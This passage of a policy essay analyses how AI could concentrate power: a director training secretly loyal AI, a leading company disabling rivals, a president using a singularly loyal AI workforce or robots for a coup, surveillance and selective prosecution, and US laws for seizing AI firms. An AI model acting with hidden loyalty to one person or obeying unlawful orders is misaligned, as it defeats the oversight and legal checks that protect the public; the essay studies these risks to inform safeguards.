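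Forethought's fictional illustration is set inside the government. The United States merges frontier AI development into a single project in 2030. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has every later system made secretly loyal to him, including the army's drones and tanks. A government takeover of AI development would therefore not by itself rule out secret loyalties, because the director needs unobserved control of training, which he could have in a company or a ministry.

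### Disabling rivals

Altman described this possibility to OpenAI's staff in October 2026. The technology news site The Information first reported his remarks in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which covered proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. Some later accounts, including one by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, called his remarks a memo and reported that he found two of the three outcomes acceptable. The fullest retelling, Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), describes a staff meeting at which he favoured one of the three.

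He favoured an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. Another outcome is the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It would merge the leading developers into one organisation, as European countries pooled their particle physics research at CERN.

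Altman called the remaining outcome the "Eliezer plan". In it, one developer builds AI that can improve itself, gains a growing economic advantage and uses it to cut rivals off from GPUs, the chips they need to train their models, or, as he put it, to "melt everyone else's GPUs". "Obviously I think that one's terrible", he told staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. The name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist. Antena 3 explains that Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs as an example of what a responsible developer might need to be able to do to stop reckless ones. He does not advocate a corporate race, and in 2023 he called for a halt to frontier development.

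Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. Disapproval of a single winner does little to prevent one, because each company can think that outcome terrible and still race for fear that someone else will win. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each further step. If every developer kept to such limits, the leader could not pull away.

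Forethought lists sabotage, buying up the chip supply, and lobbying for restrictions on competitors as ways a company could hold its rivals back. Sabotage, such as destroying chips, is a crime that the victims would probably notice. A court would have trouble telling when buying chips or lobbying had become a bid for power, because both are ordinary business.

Critics already accuse the leading companies of using rules in this way. Infobae reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up an industry regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and that Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they say it would shield the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Such models are among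 the main limits on a leader's exclusive access, so restricting them could help whichever company is ahead.

Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and help smaller companies. He cited California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also prefers that any agreed slowdown restrain only the very best models, so that those behind could catch up. Such a rule would shorten a lead, and an official could judge other proposals by whether they burden the leader more than the companies behind it.

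### Which checks would hold

All these routes work only if nobody stops the company in time, and at present many people could. The table covers a company with a year's lead that still depends on its human staff, and the same company after AI has taken over most of their work.

| Check on the company | People still do the work | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Police and armed forces | Strong: they can occupy a data centre and arrest executives | Strong only if their own systems do not run on the company's AI |
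| Courts | Moderate: a judge can order disclosure, but a case may outlast the lead | Weak, unless the court's experts can examine the company's systems |
| Electricity and permits | Strong: officials can see a large data centre and cut its power | Strong, unless the company generates its own power |
| Chip makers | Slow: without new chips the company stops growing, but its existing ones still work | Slow, and perhaps too late |
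| Cloud providers | Strong where the company rents its machines | Strong for rented machines, absent for those the company owns |
| Staff | Strong: they can refuse, resign or warn outsiders | Very weak |
| Investors | Moderate: they can withhold money and may be able to replace directors | Weak if profits pay for growth |

A year's lead alone leaves most of these checks in place. The replacement of staff does more damage to them than the lead does.

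Employees have real power today. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe one case in which they exercised it. But employees don't always use their power to restrain their leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost the whole staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days.

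Staff also affect how well the other checks work, because they are the people most likely to know that something is wrong. Police will not raid a data centre over a plan that nobody has reported. If only a chief executive and a few loyal colleagues know what the best model is doing, the state may have enough force to stop them but not know that it needs to act. Outside examiners with permanent access could provide some of the information that staff would otherwise report, provided that they understand what they see.

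Physical checks on the company's power should last longest. OpenAI's Stargate programme aims for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A company cannot hide facilities of that size or move them quickly, and it needs permits and grid connections to build them. Copies of the model's weights are easier to hide, but running enough of them to do the work of a large staff takes many computers.

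Officials must also be willing to use these powers. After the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers could turn to other models that were nearly as good. If Anthropic had been a year ahead and hospitals, banks and the armed forces had relied on its model, the same measure would have done the country far more harm. An official might then wait too long to act on a danger.

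Investors are likely to lose influence over a leading company sooner than the state does. A company that can pay for its own growth has less need to please shareholders, and Kahn reports that Anthropic was already making an operating profit by one measure in the summer of 2026. However, Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require them to disclose more about their business.

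The state therefore still has the means to stop a company with a year's lead, as long as it acts before its own forces depend on that company and while someone inside the company can still raise the alarm. But it has no rule for when officials should act. Infobae notes that no current framework directly addresses the risk of one company accumulating that much computing power.

### The East India Company

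Britain once had to bring a private company with its own army under control. The East India Company received its royal charter in 1600 as a trading business. By 1765 it had conquered Bengal and was collecting the province's taxes, and by the early nineteenth century it commanded about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

Parliament took control in stages. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan. Parliament then passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. An act of 1784 gave a board of ministers authority over the company's political and military decisions. Parliament ended most of the company's trading monopoly in India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's own soldiers rebelled,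 and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

The British state first gained the power to see what the East India Company was doing, then the power to give it orders, and took full possession only after a disaster. The Cairo Review expects a similar sequence for American AI companies. The history also shows that a state can subdue a company that governs millions of people, even one with allies in the legislature. Those allies and King George III defeated a bill to control the company in 1783, but a weaker one passed a year later.

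The comparison fails in several ways that matter for a one-year lead. Parliament could safely take 85 years because the East India Company's army was months away by sea and never threatened London, whereas an AI company's systems might be running inside the government's own offices. Parliament also had leverage because the East India Company needed the loan and had to renew its charter every twenty years. A government might not have such leverage over an AI company. The East India Company also relied on human soldiers, who could and did turn against it.

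The fate of the East India Company's subjects is also relevant to a government takeover of AI. The act of 1858 made the company's power answerable to ministers and Parliament in London, but Indians had no vote in that Parliament, and the Crown ruled them for another 89 years.

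## How a national leader could misuse government-controlled AI

A president depends on officials to carry out his orders, and their refusal can help bring him down. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening, but the refusals had already shown Congress and the public what Nixon was doing, and he left office within ten months.

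Soldiers can also refuse orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One of their commanders later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out. The Assembly voted that night to end martial law, and Yoon complied.

Tom Davidson, lead author of Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, discussed this dependence on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that even Vladimir Putin cannot collect taxes or hold the army's guns himself, so he has to keep enough people willing to do these things for him. Davidson fears that AI could replace those people.

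### A workforce that obeys one person

A Forethought study calls an AI workforce "singularly loyal" when it obeys one leader or a small group. Unlike a secret loyalty, a singular loyalty can be official policy. In one of the study's fictional scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch, put his directives first, and make only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan go ahead, and AI replaces the staff.

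Forethought expects strong pressure to make government AI systems obey the law, so it does not expect them to be servile by default. But it gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. A head of state has real authority over the armed forces and the civil service, so "obey the president" sounds like a reasonable design rule. A better rule is hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and the system has to follow one of them. A war or a pandemic could also push a government to rush AI into use before anyone has settled whom it should obey.

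AI systems may also be easier to fool than officials. A clerk who receives an order to freeze a senator's bank account can read the news, ask a colleague or call a lawyer. A model may have only the information its operators provide, and they could give it a false account of events or train it further on false claims.

Officials' ability to check a leader would weaken well before AI replaced all of them. If a ministry automated half its work, the remaining staff could still object, but only to the work they could see.

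### Taking power by force

Davidson describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. In a military coup, the plotters subvert the existing armed forces. In what he calls "self-built hard power", they build their own. In autocratisation, a politician wins an election and then removes the checks on his power, often with the support of voters who are tired of the existing system.

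A president already commands the armed forces, but only within the law. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about the risks of AI, Davidson said that American military personnel are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to share that loyalty. A president who asked them to help with a coup would probably get little help. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would change this. Davidson thinks that under current law it might be perfectly legal to program them to follow the commander in chief's instructions. He added that a coup could succeed even if only a tenth of the robots obeyed the plotter, as long as the rest did nothing during the crisis.

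Research on ordinary coups supports this last point. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers mostly join the side they expect to win, whatever they think of its cause. A small force can therefore succeed if it convinces everyone else that it has already won. Forethought cites coups carried out by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten in Ghana in 1981.

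In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Orbach (2017) accepted the general theory, including the finding that a coup is more likely to succeed when its leaders hold higher ranks. That finding is worrying here because a head of state outranks every general. But Orbach thought the evidence was narrow because seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. He also doubted Singh's claim that crowds do not matter. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, as Singh's theory suggests they should, but still lost. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. A crowd can stop a tank if its crew does not want to kill people, so replacing crewed tanks with automated ones would remove this protection.

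The fact that half of coup attempts fail offers limited reassurance. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they accept more than how strong governments are. If he is right, AI that improved a plotter's chances would mainly lead to more attempts. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because nobody there expects the army to join one.

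Building a new force would require more advanced technology. Forethought suggests that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to assemble a personal guard, using AI to design the weapons and robots to build them. At present, any sizeable arms programme employs thousands of people, some of whom would notice what it was for.

A president could not take either of these routes with the AI of 2026. But autocratisation can begin with existing AI, and elected leaders have often carried it out without AI.

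### Elected leaders who dismantle the checks

In a 2016 article that Forethought cites, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo used the term "executive aggrandizement" for elected leaders weakening the checks on their power one by one. They often do this through legal channels, such as passing a new law on judges' retirement or appointing an ally to the election commission, and no single step looks like a coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez won office in 1998. Over the next ten to twenty years, almost all the checks disappeared.

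*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, has the fullest current data. (This Altman is the political scientist David Altman.) V-Dem draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, measures both whether elections are free and fair, with free speech and free association around them, and whether courts, legislatures and the rule of law restrain the executive. V-Dem counts a country as autocratising when small yearly declines in its electoral score add up to more than 0.1.

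By that definition, 44 countries were autocratising in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Of those 44, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28, or 54 per cent, no longer are. That figure covers only declines that are still going on, so it is not the chance that a democracy in decline will fail. It leaves out Brazil and Poland, where voters replaced the government and the decline reversed, and Russia and Turkey, where the decline ended because a stable autocracy had replaced the democracy. Eight of the 13 countries that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last, so their outcome is not yet known.

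The table shows the five largest declines among countries whose scores had been fairly stable beforehand.

| Country | Last year before the decline | Change in score by 2025 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 | −0.451 | −0.03 |
| Serbia | 2009 | −0.313 | −0.02 |
| India | 2008 | −0.309 | −0.02 |
| United States | 2023 | −0.218 | −0.11 |
| Mexico | 2019 | −0.207 | −0.03 |

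V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and in 2025 the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the executive lost a third of its value that year and reached its lowest point in over a century, but the electoral scores did not fall.

These numbers rest on expert opinion, which a shared mood among experts could skew. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little sign of a worldwide democratic decline. V-Dem's margin of error also makes it uncertain whether the United States still counts as a liberal democracy. Even so, a fall of 0.22 in two years is hard to explain by mood alone.

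None of these leaders needed advanced AI. According to Nord and colleagues, governments increased media censorship in 32 of the 44 countries, repressed civil society groups more harshly in 30, and reduced the independence of election authorities in 25. Each of these methods takes staff. Davidson told AXRP that AI would help a leader who was already on this path in two ways. It could give him better strategic advice than his opponents had, if he could deny them equally good AI. On 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated that a leader who diverted one per cent of a future developer's computers could have the equivalent of a million capable people plotting for him. AI would also mean he needed fewer allies. A leader who depends on a broad coalition has to justify each step to it, which limits how far he can go.

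### What AI would add to each method

The easiest way for a leader to misuse AI would be to monitor opponents. Current models can transcribe calls, translate and summarise messages, and identify people who criticise the government. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or about one for every 180. At that ratio, the United States would need 1.9 million officers, and many of them would reveal the surveillance to others. A small team using AI could do much of the reading. Better systems could follow one person across years of records and predict what that person would do next. Today's models make too many mistakes to do that reliably, though mistakes matter less to a leader who mainly wants people to be afraid.

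The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the main legal limit on government surveillance. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the president needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security reasons. In 2018 it required a warrant for records of where a person's phone has been. But agencies have bought similar location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The law also restricts collecting information far more than analyzing what the government already holds, and AI matters most for the analysis. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans partly for this reason.

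Selective prosecution needs even less new technology. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Almost every business has broken some rule about tax, permits or record-keeping. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then attorney general, warned that a prosecutor could choose a person first and look for the offence afterwards. A model that searched every tax return and planning file of a thousand opponents could find enough offences to keep them all in court. Current models can do the searching, but they still invent facts and legal citations, so lawyers have to check the results before a judge sees them. With more reliable models, a government would no longer need most of those lawyers, who are the people most likely to resign in protest.

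The Constitution forbids prosecutors from singling people out for their politics, but the rule is hard to enforce. Under a 1996 Supreme Court decision, defendants must offer some evidence that prosecutors did not charge others in the same position before they can see the government's files, and the best evidence is usually in those files. Other limits are firmer. A 1998 law forbids the president from requesting a tax audit of a particular person, and a jury can acquit, though an opponent who wins in court may still have lost two years and their savings.

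Persuasion is harder to judge. Models can already write a different message for every voter and answer each reply. Davidson told AXRP that some studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, including one in which AI posted on Reddit and competed with human commenters for upvotes. Winning upvotes does not show that AI can change how millions of people vote, and opponents can use the same tools. A leader would gain more if he controlled a single AI adviser that most people relied on. V-Dem's data suggest that governments becoming more autocratic rely heavily on silencing critics, and a model that monitors every publication would also help a leader do that.

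American law limits persuasion by the government less than it limits the other uses. The First Amendment stops officials from censoring critics but not from promoting the government's own views. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on propaganda it has not authorised. When an agency does so anyway, the usual result is a critical opinion from Congress's auditors.

Automated police and armed forces would be the most dangerous use, but also the furthest off. Drones can already find and follow targets, and some can strike without a further command, but no army can yet replace its infantry with machines. Forethought notes that militaries currently design their AI to follow instructions and rely on human operators to ensure that it is used legally. That safeguard would disappear if machines replaced the operators. Soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, but robots would do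 so only if their makers designed them to. An 1878 law generally bars federal troops from police work, but the Insurrection Act lets the president override it during serious unrest. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power to justify emergency powers.

A leader could combine several of these methods to win elections. Current models can draft campaign strategy, pick out the voters worth contacting and file challenges to thousands of voter registrations in an afternoon. Forethought worries more about a model that plans better than any human strategist and works for only one side. American law leaves the running of elections to the states rather than the president, and they organise them through thousands of local offices under rules that Congress can change. The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids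 federal employees to use their official authority to influence an election, but exempts the president and vice president. An official who ordered a government model to plan the president's campaign would probably break the law, but it is less clear who would find out if the president entered the request himself.

### The president who inherits the model

On 14 September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for oversight of AI, writing that the only control or guardrail it needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country has one. Steven Cash, a former CIA officer, replied in November in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026) on behalf of The Steady State, a group he runs of more than 400 former senior national-security officials. He objected that Trump was presenting himself as indispensable and treating legislators and regulators as inadequate. He also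 disliked Trump's habit of calling AI "superior intelligence", arguing that "artificial" describes something people have made and can govern, whereas "superior" implies that it stands above them. The group is not neutral, since it had already concluded that the United States was moving towards authoritarian rule.

Cash writes mostly about the president's language, but a stronger objection is that Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029 and the Constitution bars him from winning another. Even someone who trusts him completely has to ask what the guardrail will be after that.

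A public body that lasts ten years will span two or three presidential inaugurations. If it were founded in mid-2027, it would span three, in 2029, 2033 and 2037. Some of these would be second terms, but seven of the ten inaugurations from 1989 to 2025 brought in someone other than the sitting president. If each new president has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the model, the chance that at least one of three would be willing is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the true figure may be much lower or higher. But the risk grows with every change of president, however trustworthy the first one is. A model that offered this much power might also attract candidates who would misuse it.

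Powers can outlast the reasons for granting them. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush signed a resolution that allowed him to use force against those responsible. Thirteen years later, Barack Obama relied on it to bomb the Islamic State, which had not existed under that name in 2001. Congress had not foreseen that use, but the resolution's wording allowed it.

An AI workforce would be more dangerous for a new president to inherit than ordinary agencies are. A new president takes over about two million civilian employees hired under earlier administrations, and needs years to replace even a small part of them. Their habits and loyalties slow the president down. An AI workforce could be given new instructions on the first day, and every copy would follow them at once.

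Present leaders have a reason to limit their own powers, because an opponent may hold those powers next. Forethought gives the examples of George Washington, who did not seek a third term, and the Senate filibuster, which a simple majority could abolish at any time but has kept. Such restraint works only while each side expects to lose power sometimes.

### What stands in a leader's way

American courts still rule against presidents, and presidents mostly comply. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. He called the justices "fools" and "lapdogs", then imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law. The ruling took effect but did not end the policy. A leader with AI lawyers could find new legal grounds for a policy faster than the courts could reject the old ones. Judges also depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders.

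Federalism is harder for AI to erode. Most American police officers work for states, counties and cities, and a president cannot dismiss them. A governor can refuse to hand over records or take the federal government to court. This protection would be weaker if all fifty states rented their AI from the same federal project.

Elections have the best record against autocratisation. Of the ten countries that V-Dem lists as recovering from it, five, including Brazil and Poland, reversed course before democracy broke down. Repairing democratic institutions takes longer than removing a leader, and Poland's score is still below its 2015 level. In the United States, the president's party lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. V-Dem's finding that American elections remain sound is weaker evidence, because V-Dem reassesses elections only in the years they are held, so its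 2025 scores reflect the 2024 vote.

AI threatens the professional civil service more directly than any other check on a leader. Since 1883, laws have protected a growing number of career officials from dismissal for their politics, so they risk less by refusing an order. The second Trump administration has tried to weaken those protections, but it has had to do so in public and against lawsuits and unions. Automating officials' work could have much the same effect while being presented as an efficiency measure, because a law against dismissing officials does little good if they no longer do the work.

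Many people would still rather have a government hold this power than a company, because governments are accountable in ways companies are not. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can impeach him or cut off funding. The Bill of Rights restrains officials but generally not private firms, so a company that reads its customers' messages does not violate the Fourth Amendment. This accountability is a strong argument for public authority over a company far in the lead. The argument is weaker if the project is classified, because voters, and perhaps most of Congress, would not know what to object to.

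AI might also weaken the economic basis of accountability. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because countries gained from having an educated and free population. Forethought compares the possible reversal of this effect to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue tend to neglect their citizens. A government that drew most of its income from a few AI companies, or from its own AI project, would depend less on its citizens' taxes and work. Its leader would have less reason to care whether they prospered and less to fear from a general strike.

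## The legal means by which the US government could take control

A president who wanted control of a company's model would need a legal basis for taking it, or at least an argument that government lawyers could defend in court. No US statute provides for the takeover of an AI company. But Congress has passed many laws, mostly for wars and trade disputes, that give officials some power over private firms, and an administration could combine them. They range from a law that lets officials ask companies questions to one that would let the government buy a company against its owners' wishes.

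### Questions, contracts and bans

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial production, lets the president demand information from companies about their capacity to meet defence needs. In October 2023 Joe Biden used it in an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their weights. He gave officials ninety days to put the duty into effect. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A permanent reporting duty would need its own statute.

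An agency that buys a model can ask for terms such as its own copy on classified machines or fewer limits on use. Ordinary contract law governs these terms, and the two sides can settle them in weeks or months. The company may refuse and lose the sale, and the government can cancel most of its contracts at any time without paying for lost profits. A company with a year's lead and plenty of private customers could afford to refuse, but most traditional defence contractors cannot. The Trump administration has asserted broad control over those contractors, according to *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* in War on the Rocks.

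Secrecy rules give the government only weak control over private AI research. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they cannot classify a company's own research unless the company does it under a government contract. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private research, but only after the inventor applies for a patent. A defence agency can then have the patent office issue an order forbidding disclosure for a year at a time, and more than 6,000 such orders are in force. A developer can avoid such an order by keeping its methods as trade secrets.

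The government could act faster through export controls. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends software or technical knowledge abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, effective the same day, and the law exempts its decisions from most ordinary court review. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person has permanent residence. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so a rule covering training methods could immediately halt much of a developer's work. But the department cannot use these controls to make a company do anything for the government, and they generally do not cover what a company has already published, including open weights.

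The defense secretary can also exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might use its products for sabotage. The secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The Pentagon used this power, known as a supply-chain risk designation, against Anthropic in early 2026. A designation can take effect within days but gives the government no access to the model. It puts pressure on the company by threatening its business, since other contractors may drop a designated supplier to be safe.

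### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the main law under which the government can order a company to work for it. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the Act's three surviving titles: Title I covers compulsory orders and the allocation of supplies, Title III covers funding for new production, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers. The original Act had seven titles, including Title II, which let the president requisition property. Congress allowed Title II to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, so the Act no longer allows the government to seize a company.

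Under Title I, an agency can make an order compulsory by giving the contract a priority rating. A company that can do the work must normally accept within fifteen working days and fill the order before any unrated ones, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. The company charges its usual price, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by the customers it keeps waiting. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can also ask a court to enforce the order. The president or an agency acting for him decides which orders the national defence requires.

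An order for priority access to a model that the company already sells would almost certainly be valid, because the army would be buying the same product as other customers and would just receive it sooner.

It is much less clear whether the government could order a company to retrain its model to stop refusing certain tasks, as the Pentagon threatened to do in its dispute with Anthropic. No court has settled the question. Government lawyers could argue that the Act covers services as well as goods, that services include development work, and that developers already adapt their models for large clients. The developer would reply that the Act lets the government have its orders filled first but does not let it redesign the product. The Commerce Department's rules support the developer, because they let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

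An order under the Defense Production Act to hand over a model's weights would be on weaker legal ground if the company sells only access to the model. The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject orders for items that it makes for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which closely describes an unreleased model. A developer that has already installed a model on the government's classified machines has less protection, because it has supplied something close to what the government is ordering. The department could also rewrite its exemptions, since the Act itself applies to anyone the president finds capable of doing the work.

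The president's power to allocate materials, services and facilities under Title I of the Defense Production Act could matter more than any order about model weights. A president could use it to make cloud companies reserve chips for a government project, which would slow every developer that depended on those companies. Administrations have rarely used this power since the Cold War, though the first Trump administration did so in 2020 to keep medical masks in the country. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as a condition of all Title I powers, but the statute requires them only for controlling distribution in the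 civilian market.

Title III of the Defense Production Act provides for loans, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, more than twice the $13.1 billion Congress had provided under it since 2020. The president can waive some of the conditions on this spending. He has done so for domestic oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

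### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them twice, to September 2026. A draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed moving the date to 11 December 2026, and Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the resulting law on 2 September. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that his administration was still using money under the Act to raise fuel production in late October, so the extension evidently took effect and the main powers were in force that autumn. Using them after 11 December would require another extension from Congress.

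Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One lets competing companies make agreements under government sponsorship, with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked it by memo for weapons makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A president could use the same section to bring willing AI developers together.

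Two writers with little else in common think the Defense Production Act gives presidents very broad powers. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, the law professor Dan Farber (2026) suggests that a truly socialist president should read the Act carefully.

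H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Act until 2031, would narrow Title I. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would let the president issue compulsory orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies himself. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of a civilian market to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential.

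### Emergency powers, shares and seizure

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. The president can do this in a day. Foreign investors own shares in the leading AI developers, and government lawyers might argue that this brings the companies under the Act, though the argument would be weak if the foreign holding were small. Courts have limited the Act's use. In 2020 judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok because the Act exempts the exchange of information, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under the Act.

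Two older laws go further but apply to narrower situations. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of wire communication facilities once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. Nobody has tested whether those facilities include data centres. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets him take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A model sold to millions of civilians is unlikely to count as such goods, but one built for the Pentagon might.

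The government can also become a shareholder. It needs the company's agreement, which usually takes months to negotiate, and money or loan authority from Congress. In August 2025 it took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in return for grants that Congress had already funded. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it gained little say over what Intel makes.

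Outright seizure normally requires an act of Congress. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1875 that the government has an inherent power to take private property for public use, but the executive branch can use that power only where Congress has authorised it. As a partial exception, a law more than a century old lets any federal agency use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for payment. A later amendment extended this to copyrighted works, but neither rule requires a company to hand over a secret file.

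### Seizure without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. No statute authorised the order, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and rejected the idea. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

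*Youngstown* is the main obstacle to a president who wants to seize an AI company by order. Congress's decision a year later to let the requisition power lapse strengthens the case against him. But his lawyers would try to argue that some existing statute authorizes the seizure, and judges have often read emergency laws broadly in national security cases.

Winning in court would also help an AI company less than it helped the steel companies. Truman held the mills for 55 days before the Court ruled, and the owners then got them back. In that time the government could copy a model's weights to machines in several agencies. A judge could order officials to delete the copies, but the company would have no way to check that they had.

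### Free speech and the behaviour of a model

A developer might also argue that an order to retrain its model violates the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. It would say that deciding what a model will say is like editing a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court gave this argument some support by treating social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that such choices might not be protected if a company left them to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

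The argument is strongest for a model that answers questions from the public and weak for one that flies a drone or sorts tax records, because those tasks express very little. The government may also specify what it wants when it buys something for its own use. A developer has a better case if officials punish it for its public statements. In *NRA v. Vullo*, another 2024 decision, the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to suppress views they dislike.

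### What compensation could cost

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. Courts usually award the market value on the day of the taking. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg News, that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

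If the government had taken the whole company at the March valuation, it would have owed the shareholders $852 billion. Six months later it might have owed $1.4 trillion, about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Borrowing that much at 4 per cent interest would cost $56 billion a year. Congress would have to approve spending on that scale. The government would get the buildings, the chips and the weights, but it could not compel the staff to stay.

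Taking only a copy of the weights could be far cheaper, because courts base compensation on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. If the company kept its model and customers, a court might decide that it had lost only the licence fee the government would otherwise have paid. If that fee were, for illustration, $5 billion a year and the model were out of date after two years, the government would owe $10 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the company's value. The loss would be much larger if officials passed the weights to competitors. Still, the cheapest way to take a model may also give a president his own copy to command, so the cost of compensation is a weak safeguard against misuse.

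### What happened after earlier takeovers

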